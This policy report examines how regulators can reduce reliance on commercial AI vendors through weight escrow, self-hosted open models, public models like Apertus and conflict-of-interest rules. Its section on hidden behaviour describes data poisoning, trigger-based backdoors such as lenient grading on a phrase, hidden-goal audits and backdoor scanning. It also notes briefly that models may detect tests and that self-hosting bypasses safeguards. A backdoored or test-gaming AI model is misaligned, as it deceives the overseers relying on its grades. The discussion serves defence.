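The ministry also tells regulators to check for suitable shared government platforms before buying anything new. Sharing a platform saves money, but it makes access easier to remove. When GSA suspended Claude on USAi, every agency that used the platform lost access to the model there.

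### Depositing a copy of the model

The most far-reaching contract term would require the developer to deposit the model's weights, or parameters, with a neutral third party. Companies have long made such arrangements, called escrow, for the source code of software they depend on. The third party would release the weights to the oversight body under conditions named in the contract, such as the developer going bankrupt or refusing service without justification. The oversight body could then run the model for its own work, but not sell or share it.

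Holding a copy of a model protects well against a vendor's decision to withdraw it, as the Pentagon's version of Claude shows. Lin found it undisputed that once Claude was deployed on the Pentagon's systems, Anthropic could not alter it, shut it down or see the department's prompts. The model also could not change by itself.

Keeping a usable copy of a model's weights on deposit is expensive. Running the model takes suitable chips, software, and people who can maintain both, and a body that starts looking for these after a cut-off will wait a long time. The deposit has to include the software and instructions, and somebody has to test that the copy works. Developers would resist, because a thief who obtained the weights would have the whole product. A body with 40 reviewers lacks the bargaining power to insist, though a government buying for all its regulators might have enough.

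A deposit does very little to protect the body from its own government. The Pentagon had working copies that Anthropic couldn't reach, and officials still instructed staff to remove them within 180 days. A copy held abroad is safer from a foreign government, but export controls could prevent the developer from depositing it there.

An order from an oversight body's own government to stop using a model calls for a legal remedy. In 2026 the vendor, Anthropic, went to court and won in California on its own rights to free speech and due process, not on any right of the FDA to choose its tools. If the company had accepted the order, there would have been no ruling for regulators to benefit from. A legislature could protect oversight bodies more firmly by writing into their founding statutes that ministers may not dictate or withdraw the software they use, except on security grounds that a court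 can review.

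## Running open-weight models in house

An oversight body can download an open-weight model without negotiating for a deposited copy. Once the model runs on the body's own computers, no vendor can read the body's questions or switch the model off. However, the body has to do work that Microsoft or OpenAI would otherwise do, and the model keeps whatever behavior its developer trained into it.

### From download to replacement

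The body starts by choosing a base model, the downloaded model on which the rest of the system depends. Public rankings can narrow the list, but the body should make the final choice by testing models on its own settled cases, as it would for a panel. It should also consider the model's size, which determines what hardware is needed.

Someone then has to read the licence, because terms can change from one version to the next. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, lists Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot, as restricted in use and the later Kimi K2.5 as unrestricted. The body should also find out who trained the model and on what. The EU's AI Act doesn't help much with this. According to Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights* (2026), it exempts developers of open-source models from some duties to document their models and inform those who build on them, although they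 must still publish a summary of the training content.

CCBE's *Guide technique sur l'utilisation des outils et modèles d'intelligence artificielle* (2026), written for European lawyers, lists several hardware arrangements, including machines on site, one's own machines in a private or shared data centre, and one's own model on someone else's infrastructure. Ordinary processors are enough only for small models. The UK Department for Business and Trade's *Using self-hosted large language models (LLMs) securely in government* (2025) explains that some of the department's teams had run open models on ordinary processors, but that more powerful models such as Llama and Mistral need graphics processing units (GPUs), the specialised chips that run most AI.

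An oversight body can adapt the model to its documents in two main ways. In retrieval-augmented generation, software cuts the documents into passages, finds the ones closest in meaning to a question, and gives them to the model with the question. In fine-tuning, engineers train the model further on examples, which changes its parameters. Retrieval is easier to keep up to date, and staff can check an answer against the retrieved passages.

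After testing the system on settled cases, the body freezes it by storing the parameters, the software that runs them, the prompts and the settings. Users of commercial products can't do this. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, and beSpacific's *Shifting Sands, A Cautionary Tale* cites this to warn courts that their tools depend on underlying technology they do not control. With a frozen model, an official can rerun in September a summary produced in March and get the same or nearly the same result. Small differences may remain because GPUs can add numbers in a different order when they handle several requests at once.

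The programs around the model still need security patches, and staff should rerun the tests after each patch. When the body replaces the model, it should keep the old version for as long as anyone can appeal against a decision that the model influenced.

### What public bodies have built

The fullest account of an oversight body running open-weight models in house comes from the Central Bank of Bosnia and Herzegovina. *Offline NLP Assistants for Internal Knowledge Access in a Central Bank* (Hajdarevic and Selimovic, 2026) describes two tools that work without an internet connection, one that searches internal documents and a chatbot that answers employees' questions about personnel rules.

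The search tool covered 1,318 documents, split into 7,247 passages. Indexing them took about two hours on a server with 16 gigabytes of memory and no GPU. Searching for an exact phrase put a relevant passage among the top three results for 17 of 30 typical queries, compared with 22 for searching by meaning and 26 for a combination of the two.

The chatbot did less well. It used a version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 with only 1.5 billion parameters, and in a representative run it took 53.5 seconds to answer. The bank's documents fully supported 22 of the chatbot's 30 answers, partly supported six and did not support two. When the documents did not contain the answer, the chatbot was supposed to say that it could not confirm the information, but it did so in only 4 of 10 cases. Hajdarevic and Selimovic graded the answers themselves, and the tools were only just moving into pilot use. A bank can evidently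 run a useful search tool on an old server, but grading incident reports would take a much larger model.

Staff at the Cour de cassation, France's highest court for civil and criminal cases, built the software that hides names in judgments before publication. The court (2025) found that developing tools in house was much cheaper than hiring contractors and made it easier to control its data and to keep systems on its own servers or in a secure cloud. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, has its own language model, Galileo. MeriTalk reported that the office was preparing to extend Galileo's use while moving all its systems to the cloud. An oversight body that runs its own model in the cloud still chooses the model, but another company may control the machines.

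The British charity mySociety uses a fine-tuned version of Meta's Llama to help flag immigration correspondence on WhatDoTheyKnow, its website for freedom-of-information requests, according to its *Running open LLM models* (2025). The task is narrow enough for a fairly small model to learn, and the correspondence is too personal to send to an outside vendor.

A University of Sydney team built a more ambitious tool, an assistant for officials who work on trade and nutrition, where corporate lobbying is heavy. Ciriello, Thow and Chen (2026) explain in *Policymakers need sovereign AI, not commercial gadgets* that they selected peer-reviewed research, indexed each source by hand and required every answer to rest on that collection. Officials from national governments and the United Nations helped design the tool and criticised it in workshops.

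Ciriello and colleagues tried the system on two platforms. The web-based platform was cheaper and easier to access than the locally run one, but it was harder to adapt and protected data less well. Most of the ongoing work was updating and re-indexing the evidence and monitoring for bias. Both the research and the model's answers still favoured English-language material. The team gives no accuracy figures, so their account is better evidence of the labour involved than of the quality of the answers.

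### What it would cost the invented regulator

The memory a model needs is roughly its number of parameters times the space each one takes up. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). Compressed to four bits, or half a byte, per parameter, it takes up 1.4 terabytes. A server with eight GPUs of 288 gigabytes each has 2.3 terabytes of GPU memory, which leaves 0.9 terabytes for the text being processed.

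If such a server costs $500,000 and lasts four years, it costs $125,000 a year. Drawing 14 kilowatts around the clock, it uses about 123,000 kilowatt-hours a year. At 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity costs about $18,000, or perhaps $25,000 with cooling. The regulator also needs at least two engineers, since one will sometimes be ill or on holiday. At $150,000 each, two engineers cost $300,000 a year, about twice as much as the server, electricity and cooling combined.

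A small model is a cheaper alternative. Google's Gemma 4 31B has 31 billion parameters, and at one byte per parameter it fits on a single GPU in a $15,000 workstation.

| Yearly cost | Kimi K3 on one server | Gemma 4 31B on one GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | $125,000 | $4,000 |
| Electricity and cooling | $25,000 | $2,000 |
| Two engineers | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| Total | $450,000 | $306,000 |

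These prices and salaries are assumptions, and a real quotation could easily be 50% higher, but that would not change the conclusion. The large model costs $45 for each of the 10,000 reports, compared with the earlier estimate of 75 cents for a commercial model. In total, it costs as much as employing six reviewers. The small model costs only a third less because it needs the same engineers.

The server would also be idle most of the time. If the software processes 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words) for each report, the year's work is 500 million tokens, which takes 69 hours at 2,000 tokens a second. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, says open models can be more cost-effective than closed ones. On these figures, that would be true only for a body with more than about 600,000 reports a year, or for several bodies that share a server.

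Renting is cheaper for a small body. Renting eight GPUs for 2,000 working hours a year, at an assumed $40 an hour for all eight, costs $80,000, compared with $150,000 a year to own a server. But the body then depends on a host again, and the host may be a company it oversees. If the body owns only one server, a breakdown stops all the work, and a second server adds $150,000 a year.

Other organisations also struggle to run open models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports a survey of 1,411 developers, of whom 27% named computing costs as a challenge and 24% named maintenance. Only 17% said the models weren't good enough. Developers got open models into production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones.

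### How far open models lag behind

On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was about three months behind the frontier, by the measure used in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). Raschka measures an open model's lag by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on an index of many tests. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

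Other measurements from 2026 mostly give longer gaps. Epoch AI put the average gap between January and late May at four months. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Barry, reports a gap of six to seven months in cyberattack and defence skills in October. A US government centre found a gap of about eight months in the spring (NIST, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, 2026). In July it judged another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, to be about as capable as a closed model released six months before it.

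Benchmarks may also overstate open models' abilities. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi thought the model probably did better on tests than in practice, and guessed that it was six months behind, more than the benchmarks suggested. Mozilla's figures show where an oversight body might notice the gap. On expert knowledge work, Claude Fable 5 led Kimi K3 by 92 Elo points, which implies that graders would prefer its work about 63% of the time. On a test of finding several facts in a million-token text, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% and the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro scored 41%. An auditor using an open model on a very long case file should therefore rely on retrieval or split the file, rather than paste it in whole.

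Hardware limits widen the gap. According to Mozilla, the best open model of any size scored three points below the top of a general index, the best that fits on one server scored ten points below, and the best that fits on a single GPU scored 23 points below. Mozilla's server presumably had less memory than the one in the budget above, since the best model it could fit scored seven points lower than the best open model.

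How quickly the body approves and replaces models may matter more than any of this. Suppose it downloads a model that is three months behind, spends six months on approval and testing, and then uses it for a year. The model will be nine months behind on its first day of use and 21 months behind on its last, or 15 on average. How much this lag harms oversight depends on the task.

### What changes for each risk

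The body removes almost all of its exposure if it owns the machines and keeps them off the internet, as the Bosnian bank did. Renting servers or letting a contractor manage them brings some of the exposure back.

The body is also much less likely to lose access to its model, although its own government can still forbid the model and the developer can stop publishing new versions. Hosting the model gives the body control over filters too. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) warns that anyone who hosts an open-weight model can bypass its safeguards. This is dangerous in the wrong hands, but it would let a regulator avoid the refusals it might get from a commercial model.

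Running a model in house does little to prevent shared errors, because open and closed models may have learned from the same text or from each other's outputs (distillation). Thezvi describes Kimi K3, for example, as "somewhat distilled". A regulator that downloads a model to avoid relying on a firm it oversees could therefore still get some of the mistakes that firm's models make.

Reviewers will lose skill at reading reports just as fast with an in-house model as with a commercial one, but the engineers who run an in-house model learn how it works and where it fails. SUERF's *Generative artificial intelligence in central banking* recommends that central banks build such technical skills in house so that they do not rely uncritically on "black box" products.

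Slant is harder to assess. The body writes the standing instructions itself, so a vendor can't add a preference to them or change the model without the body's involvement. But the model still has any preferences it acquired in training.

### Hidden behaviour in downloaded models

In data poisoning, an attacker deliberately influences what a model learns by planting text where a developer is likely to collect it for training. The aim may be to create a backdoor, behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. For example, a poisoned model might grade most incident reports normally but grade any report containing an odd phrase as minor. The hypothetical regulator could test the model on 650 settled reports and find nothing wrong, because none of them would contain the phrase.

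In October 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 poisoned training documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor, which made a model produce gibberish after a trigger. The number was about the same for models with 600 million and 13 billion parameters, although the larger models were trained on far more clean text. It remains unclear whether so few documents could produce a subtler behaviour, such as leniency towards one company.

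Auditors can sometimes detect a model's hidden goal, but their success depends heavily on what they can access. In March 2025, Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and challenged four teams to find it. The three teams that had the parameters and the training data succeeded, and the one that could only ask the model questions failed. An oversight body that runs an open-weight model falls between these two levels of access because it has the parameters but not the training data.

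In February 2026, Microsoft researchers published a backdoor scanner that needs only a model's parameters. It extracts memorised fragments of training text from the model and checks whether any of them acts like a trigger. They tested it on models of up to 14 billion parameters, and it works best on backdoors that always produce the same output. Kimi K3 is 200 times as large as the largest model they tested, and a backdoor that made its grades more lenient would produce different words every time. A clean scan would therefore be mildly reassuring at most.

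Fully open models are easier to inspect because their developers publish the training data and code along with the parameters. As mySociety explains, this lets others recreate the model step by step and audit what went into it. Few leading models are fully open. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none came with the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. A public consortium in Switzerland has released a fully open model. Nobody can read trillions of words of training data, but investigators who suspect a particular phrase or company can search for it.

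A small body can take some cheaper precautions. It can download the model from the developer's own page and check that the file's checksum, a kind of digital fingerprint, matches the published one. This catches copies that someone altered along the way, but not problems from the original training. Comparing the model's answers with those of another developer's model would catch some of those problems.

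### Closed models on the body's own premises

Some vendors will install a closed model inside a customer's building. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026) reviews what large American companies sell to governments that want more control. The strictest products, from Google, Microsoft and Amazon, run on premises or in secure facilities, cut off from the vendor's main cloud and sometimes from the internet. Security-cleared local staff manage them. Most customers are in defence, national security or critical infrastructure.

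Such an installation reduces exposure about as well as an open-weight model does and can offer a more capable model, but it protects less well against being cut off. Meinhardt and colleagues report doubts about how isolated these systems are, and think many European defence agencies may still be vulnerable to a "kill switch". A vendor can also decline to renew the licence or supply updates.

The bigger drawback for an oversight body is that it can't inspect the model. OpenAI's products for governments, for example, do not let customers inspect or modify the underlying system. A regulator of AI companies that ran an overseen firm's model this way would have fewer ways to test it for slant than if it had downloaded an open-weight one, and it would remain that firm's customer. A body whose work has nothing to do with AI companies, such as a food inspectorate, has less reason to worry and might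 reasonably prefer the better model.

Both approaches usually depend on Nvidia, which designs most of the chips. Moving to a rival such as AMD means rewriting a lot of code. If an oversight body has a dispute with the maker of its servers, the ones it already has will keep working, but it may have trouble buying more.

### When the best open models are Chinese

Until about 2025, a body that wanted a strong open model would usually have chosen one of Meta's Llama models. Lambert (2026) wrote in February, in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, that all the open models attracting attention over the previous year had come from China. In August, according to Mozilla, seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, were open-weight and built in China.

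A Chinese company can't see or switch off a model that runs offline in another country, so this dependence is milder than dependence on a foreign vendor and mostly concerns the future. If Moonshot or Alibaba stopped publishing its best models, by choice or on Beijing's orders, the body would keep a working model that slowly became outdated. A Western government could also ban the models, which could force the body to remove its copy. Mozilla notes that Washington debated a ban in 2026 and decided against it.

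Bias is the more immediate concern, since tests have found it in DeepSeek's models. How much it matters depends on what the oversight body is examining. A bias on Chinese politics may never affect a review of hospital accounts, but it could affect a case about a Chinese exporter.

American alternatives are improving. Amazon released Ergo on 1 December, and Uptime Institute's *Open-weights models fuel appetite for on-premises AI* (2026) reports that Meta returned to downloadable models in August with one for laptops and desktops, and that larger versions were due within months. By Raschka's figures, Ergo is 84 days of progress behind Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is less time than many public bodies take to approve any software. But Amazon, Meta, Google and OpenAI are companies that a Western regulator of AI is likely to oversee. Outside China, the only developers that avoid this conflict are smaller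 companies and the public institutions that build open models.

A regulator with its own server can run models from more than one country. Ergo has about 1.1 trillion parameters, so at four bits each it takes up 0.55 terabytes. Kimi K3 takes up 1.4, so together they would use 1.95 of the server's 2.3 terabytes. That leaves little room, but enough for a body with so few reports. The regulator could use each model to check the other for national or corporate slant, and no vendor would see its questions.

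## Publicly owned models and computing

A regulator that oversees Amazon, Google and OpenAI can also get models from public institutions. In several countries, governments and universities pay for supercomputers, training data and complete models. These projects, often called public AI, make an oversight body less reliant on companies but can make it more reliant on a government. How much more depends mostly on who runs the projects.

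### Three tests

*Public AI* (Sieker, Tarkowski and colleagues, 2025), a white paper for the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, defines public AI infrastructure by three characteristics. Anyone can use, inspect and connect the components (public attributes), the components serve public goals (public functions), and the public governs, funds or produces them (public control). The state doesn't have to own the components, as long as public bodies can steer their owners.

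A project can pass one test and fail another. Anyone can download Meta's Llama models, for example, but Meta decides what goes into them and does not disclose enough about how it trained them. For an oversight body, public control is the most important test and the vaguest. Control by an independent board or by a minister's office could count as public control, but a body that audits the minister could safely rely only on the board.

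Sieker and colleagues rank projects on six levels. The lowest level consists of components that companies share, such as PyTorch, a software library from Meta. The fifth includes OLMo, a fully open model that the non-profit Allen Institute for AI trained on Google's computers. The top level combines public data, models and computing, as in Alia, from the Barcelona Supercomputing Center. They describe such systems as free from commercial dependencies, which goes too far because the Barcelona centre's supercomputer runs on Nvidia chips.

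### What each layer offers

An AI system has several layers, and an oversight body can depend on a company at any of them. Apertus, a fully open model first released in September 2025, is a good example to examine layer by layer. Two Swiss federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, built it with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS).

When a public data centre runs the model, no AI company sees the oversight body's questions or can block them. But Alps, the supercomputer on which the team trained Apertus, uses Nvidia's GH200 chips (Schulthess, 2026, slides in *Sovereign AI and Data*). Schulthess, who directs the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS), thinks Switzerland can be digitally sovereign but not autonomous.

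Public computers are also busy. In Netzwoche's *Wie das CSCS und Apertus die KI-Zukunft der Schweiz sichern* (2026), Schulthess says that Alps has been full almost from its first day, partly because of Apertus. The invented regulator needs only about 69 hours a year on an eight-GPU server, but it needs some of that time every working day, and a research centre that allocates time to projects may not be able to promise that.

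If a model's training data is public, an oversight body can search it, which isn't possible with Kimi or Llama. Martin Jaggi, one of the leaders of Apertus, told the IT company ti&m that the team trains only on publicly available text and respects websites' requests to be left out. Software then selects roughly the best third of the text and removes toxic content using published criteria.

Some dependence on private companies remains here too. Netzwoche's *Schweizer KI Apertus und Protons KI-Assistent Lumo spannen zusammen* (2026) reports that the researchers will get voluntary feedback from users of an assistant made by Proton, a private company. The dependence is mild, but one company's customers will influence how the model improves.

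The main advantage of a publicly owned model is that its developer is not one of the overseen firms, so the model cannot be biased in favour of an AI company that built it. It can still have other biases. *Swiss AI shows bias despite transparency efforts* (Ibrahim, 2025) reports that Apertus reproduces biases already present in large commercial systems. Apertus probably shares some of those systems' errors too.

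The top layer is the service that answers queries. It spares a small oversight body the cost of servers and engineers, but whoever runs it can see the body's queries, just as a commercial host can. An oversight body therefore needs to know who operates the service as well as who trained the model.

### What the proposals would build

Sieker and colleagues want governments to ensure that at least one fully open model stays close to the frontier. They call this a capstone model and would surround it with smaller specialised ones. They also want public computing for open projects, shared datasets, and money for people who can develop and use the models. *Public AI*, a related article on the OECD's AI site, says the goal should be to reduce dependence on commercial systems rather than to compete with them. These aims conflict somewhat, since a model close to the frontier would compete with commercial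 systems even if nobody intended it to.

In *The National Security Case for Public AI*, written for Vanderbilt University's policy accelerator, Sitaraman and Pascal go further on ownership. They want the US government to build and run its own data centres and cloud, organise public data, train models, and hire the staff for this work. Private AI companies would still operate, but under rules like those for public utilities. According to Sieker and colleagues' summary, these rules would stop one company from controlling several layers, require equal treatment of customers and limit foreign ownership.

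The argument about staff is the most useful for oversight bodies. Sitaraman and Pascal expect that people who build AI systems for the government will also be better at judging what companies offer it. That expertise would help a regulator even if the public model were mediocre. But their paper is about national security, and a system that the executive owns and operates would not protect an auditor from the executive.

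### What exists in late 2026

Most public money has gone into computing for research, and none of the programmes described here was designed for regulators handling confidential files. The United States' pilot of the National AI Research Resource gives researchers and teachers access to computers, data and training. A federal task force estimated in 2023 that the full version would cost $2.6 billion over six years. Sitaraman and Pascal call the pilot small and "not truly public". The European Union's AI Factories are supercomputers funded by both public and private money that mainly serve startups and research institutions. Canada and India also have computing programmes.

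Apertus comes in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Version 1.5, released on 24 July 2026, accepts images and can reason before it answers. Both sizes are available through the Public AI Inference Utility, the model's official deployer outside Switzerland. According to Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026), the model can process 262,144 tokens at once, four times as many as before, and anyone can chat with the smaller version without logging in. CSCS is starting its own service, which will be open only to its users and Swiss academics.

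Ibrahim (2026) reports in *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* that people had downloaded Apertus more than four million times by September, but the project's community lead knew of only about 70 outside deployments. The canton of Ticino uses a version of the small Apertus model to translate administrative documents. Artificialy, the company that adapted it, often prefers Apertus for translation between Switzerland's national languages. About 40% of the training data is in languages other than English.

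Apertus is much weaker on harder work. Ibrahim found that on the team's own benchmarks, the original 70-billion-parameter version scored well below top open models of its size in programming, mathematics and reasoning, although the Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus* page calls it competitive with them. An engineer at Artificialy estimated that the first version was already about two years behind the best American models at launch. Jaggi estimated that fully open models in general were only a few months behind open-weight models, which were themselves a few months behind the frontier. The benchmarks fit the engineer's estimate better.

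Liip, a digital agency in Zurich, tested Apertus in a search tool that answers citizens' questions. Version 1.5 followed instructions better and refused more readily when it lacked information. It still lagged in faithfulness, the extent to which the sources support every part of an answer, which would also matter to an auditor. Liip has not used the model for clients. It traced one wrong answer about Zurich's population partly to the retrieval software, which had picked an outdated source, so better software around the model would remove some errors.

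### Which oversight bodies use public models

The clearest case is the Swiss Federal Supreme Court, whose internal assistant, ChatTF, offers Apertus and Llama 3.3 alongside commercial models such as ChatGPT and Gemini, according to Brunner (2026), in *Open Source AI @ Swiss Federal Supreme Court*. Software removes identifying details from prompts before sending them to the commercial models, then restores the details in the answers. Prompts to Apertus and Llama are sent unchanged.

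This is a sensible way to match the model to the secrecy of the question. It protects the parties better than it protects the court's thinking, because an anonymised prompt can still reveal which legal question a judge is working on. The court requires training before anyone uses ChatTF and forbids using it to draft decisions. Jaggi described the court's use of Apertus as a pilot, and there are no published figures on how often staff choose it over the commercial models. The Bulgarian audit office's assistant, which a public research institute developed, is another example of this approach.

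The Swiss parliament, which oversees the government, chose models other than Apertus for its own AI assistant, PIA. It approved a one-year pilot in September 2026 because some members had been uploading confidential committee papers to ChatGPT and Claude. The pilot will cost up to 150,000 francs, or about 600 francs for each of the 246 members, whose staff can also use PIA. Fichter (2026) found in *Welche Sprachmodelle stecken hinter der neuen "KI" für das Bundesparlament?* that the models come from Alibaba, Google and the French company Mistral, even though Swisscom, which runs PIA, is a strategic partner of the Swiss AI Initiative.

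The parliament's choice suggests that local operation mattered more to it than a local model, which is reasonable for a body that wants good summaries. But members who use PIA to prepare questions for the government are relying on Swisscom, a company in which that government manages the state's majority stake. Nobody has suggested that Swisscom reads their prompts, but under the reasoning in the Austrian data protection case, dependence could be a problem even without interference.

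### Who should govern a public model

For auditing a ministry, a model run by that ministry is worse than a commercial service from a company with no interest in the result. The alternatives differ in who appoints the managers, who pays and who can change the model. The table shows how each would normally work.

| Operator | Who appoints | Who funds | Who can change the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministry | The minister | The ministry's budget | The ministry |
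| Separate statutory body | Parliament or government, for fixed terms | Parliament, ideally for several years at a time | The body's board |
| Service owned by several watchdogs | The watchdogs | Fees from their budgets | The watchdogs, by vote |
| University consortium | The universities | Research grants, mostly from the state | The researchers |
| International institution | Member states | Contributions from member states | A council of member states |

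A separate statutory body could have the protections good regulators have, such as fixed terms, dismissal only for serious misconduct and a ban on ministers' instructions. The statute should also forbid ministers from seeing the logs. But Gilardi and Maggetti found that legal independence explained very little of how independent regulators were in practice. The body's funding probably matters more than the wording of the statute, because a government that can cut the budget every year can easily punish the body.

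A service that several watchdogs own together gives them the most control, and sharing the cost makes it affordable. At the earlier prices, two servers with electricity and cooling would cost $300,000 a year and four engineers $600,000. Split among ten bodies, that is $90,000 each, compared with $450,000 for the invented regulator's own server and engineers. Ten bodies with that regulator's workload would use about 690 hours of server time a year, so capacity wouldn't be a problem.

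Sharing a service is difficult because watchdogs also check one another. A court that reviews a regulator's decisions should not send its questions to a service the regulator helps run, and an audit office may have to audit several of its co-owners. Courts probably need their own service. The others could keep separate logs and encryption keys, although the engineers would still have some access. If all ten used the same model, they would make the same mistakes, so the service should offer at least two models and let each member decide when to upgrade.

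A university consortium is good at building models but has weaker reasons to serve auditors. Its researchers want to publish and try new methods, while an auditor wants the same model to keep working for years. Academic freedom protects the researchers' daily work but doesn't guarantee their budget, so the consortium may also be less independent of the government than it looks. The ETH Board, which oversees the two universities behind Apertus, helps fund the project, according to EPFL's *Apertus* page. The Swiss government appoints the board's members.

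An international institution is the hardest for any one government to control. The OECD article mentions proposals for a "CERN for AI", named after the physics laboratory near Geneva that many countries fund jointly. A national auditor could use such an institution's model to examine its own government without much worry that the government controls the model. However, setting up the institution would take years of negotiation, large contributors would have more influence than small ones, and the host country or a chip-exporting country could still put pressure on it.

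The choice matters less if the model's weights are public, because a body that distrusts the operator can keep and run its own copy. It therefore makes sense for universities or an international institution to build open models and for the watchdogs to run them. Governance of the builder would then mainly affect future versions. An overseer could accept a consortium with insecure funding, because the worst likely outcome would be an ageing model rather than a sudden loss of access.

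### Cost and capability

The most obvious objection is the cost of training. Apertus took more than 10 million GPU hours of computing, according to EPFL. At the $5 per GPU hour assumed earlier, that would cost more than $50 million, although Alps' older chips would rent for less. By comparison, the hypothetical regulator's 40 reviewers cost about $3 million a year. A country can afford to train such a model even though no watchdog could, and each additional user's copy costs almost nothing.

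Alps also serves weather forecasting, chemistry and astrophysics, and Apertus takes a significant share of Switzerland's public computing. Apertus's community lead told Ibrahim that this allocation is controversial. A government could reasonably conclude that the same money would do more for oversight if spent on shared servers running the best open-weight models, whoever made them.

This argument is strong while public models are so far behind. Imanol Schlag of ETH Zurich, another of the project's leaders, replies in the release announcement (CSCS, 2026) that Apertus is meant to be trustworthy and transparent, not to compete with frontier models. That is a good defence for translation but a weaker one for grading incident reports, where transparency does not make up for missed violations. The gap may also close slowly. Jaggi expected an entirely new model towards the end of 2026, but the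 official roadmap now gives 2027.

For now, a model like Apertus may be most useful in oversight as a check on other models' grades, because its developer has no stake in the AI market. At four bits per parameter, the large version takes up 35 gigabytes, which would fit on the hypothetical regulator's server beside Kimi K3 and Amazon's Ergo. Before comparing its grades with theirs, the regulator would have to measure Apertus's accuracy on settled cases.

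### Political control and the label "sovereign"

Critics of public AI also worry that governments will shape the models' output. In an earlier paper that Sieker and colleagues discuss, Mozilla supports public AI but warns against overdependence on governments and public funding. It wants an ecosystem that neither big companies nor governments can control alone. Open training data makes crude interference easier to detect because outsiders can look for what someone added or removed, but few could afford to retrain the model to measure the effect of those changes.

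Withdrawing funding is a simpler form of control and leaves no trace in the training data. Branches of a state can also disagree about supporting public AI. In March 2026, both chambers of the Swiss parliament backed a motion for sovereign digital infrastructure that the government had wanted them to reject, according to Netzwoche's *Nationalrat will eine souveräne Schweizer KI-Infrastruktur* (2026). The government now has to carry out the motion.

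Another objection is that companies sell ordinary products as sovereign ones. In ti&m's interview *Digital sovereignty has become a marketing concept*, Christian Laux recommends examining actual dependencies instead of debating ideology. The American "sovereign" products described earlier may keep data in the customer's country while the vendor keeps control of the model.

Schulthess's slides divide sovereignty into control of infrastructure, data, models and operations, and a buyer can test such claims by asking about each. In PIA's case, the data stays in Switzerland and a Swiss company operates the system, but the models come from elsewhere. An oversight body should also ask whether it oversees any of the parties in control.

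### News organisations

Journalists have more reason than most to avoid state-run AI tools. A government that hosted a newsroom's assistant could learn which official the newsroom was investigating, and readers might doubt the coverage even if the government never looked. But a newsroom can still use a publicly funded model if the state doesn't run the service.

Bajour, an online news outlet in Basel, runs Apertus locally to prepare political news for its daily newsletter and to search years of transcripts from the cantonal parliament. Reporters can trace a politician's positions over time and compare past statements with later actions. Because the model runs locally, neither the canton nor an AI company sees the searches. Samuel Hufschmid, an editor at Bajour, told CSCS that "with Apertus, we know what we're building on".

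Bajour is making its tools available to other newsrooms through a shared publishing system, We.Publish. This could help small newsrooms that can't afford their own engineers, but they would have to trust the host with their searches. A cooperative owned by publishers could serve the press as the shared service would serve watchdogs. Since newspapers compete for stories, the cooperative would have to keep each newspaper's searches secret from the others as well as from the state.

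## Conflict-of-interest rules for buying AI from overseen firms

Most oversight bodies will keep buying some AI from commercial vendors, because running models in house costs more and public models are weaker. Conflict-of-interest rules would limit which vendors they can buy from and which cases each model can work on. How strict those rules should be depends partly on whether models favour the companies that made them.

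### Whether models favour their makers

Some do, slightly. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) tested three models from each of seven companies, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.3. They collected 206 negative news stories about the companies, mostly from The New York Times and the technology forum Hacker News. They published their hypotheses and methods before querying the models.

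They then asked the models about the stories, using 25 prompt templates. Some templates asked for a summary, and others asked whether the author was fair or whether a customer should boycott the company. Two, which were close to a regulator's work, asked whether the story was a reason to regulate the company more and how regulators should respond. Other models, which were not told which model had written each response, scored the response's language, content and completeness from 1 to 5, with higher scores for responses that favoured the company.

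Comparing average scores would be misleading, because some models are kinder to everyone and some stories are worse than others. Finke and Casper therefore fitted this equation:

score = average + model + story + judge + template + θχ + error

The four terms after the average correct for a lenient model, a mild story, a generous judge and a soft question. χ is +½ if the story is about the model's own maker and −½ if it is not, so θ measures how much more favourable a company's models are to it than to others. A θ of 1 would mean the models were as favourable as possible to their maker and as unfavourable as possible to everyone else. The last column of the table converts θ to points on the five-point scale.

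| Company | θ | 95% interval | Points out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | 0.148 | 0.135 to 0.161 | 0.59 |
| DeepSeek | 0.082 | 0.065 to 0.099 | 0.33 |
| Anthropic | 0.047 | 0.031 to 0.064 | 0.19 |
| OpenAI | 0.036 | 0.023 to 0.048 | 0.14 |
| Alibaba | 0.004 | −0.015 to 0.022 | 0.02 |
| Meta | −0.003 | −0.017 to 0.012 | −0.01 |
| Google | −0.011 | −0.025 to 0.002 | −0.04 |

For the first four companies, chance is a very unlikely explanation (p < 0.00001 after correcting for seven tests). Finke and Casper found no such evidence for the other three. The effects are small, though Finke and Casper point out that a usable model could never come near a θ of 1. At each of the four companies, the newest model was the least partial or tied for least partial. This may mean that models are improving, or that newer ones are better at detecting tests.

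A keyword search suggested that Claude models doubted whether a story was genuine in 22% of responses about Anthropic, compared with 9% of responses about other companies. This difference would be a particular problem in a regulator's summaries.

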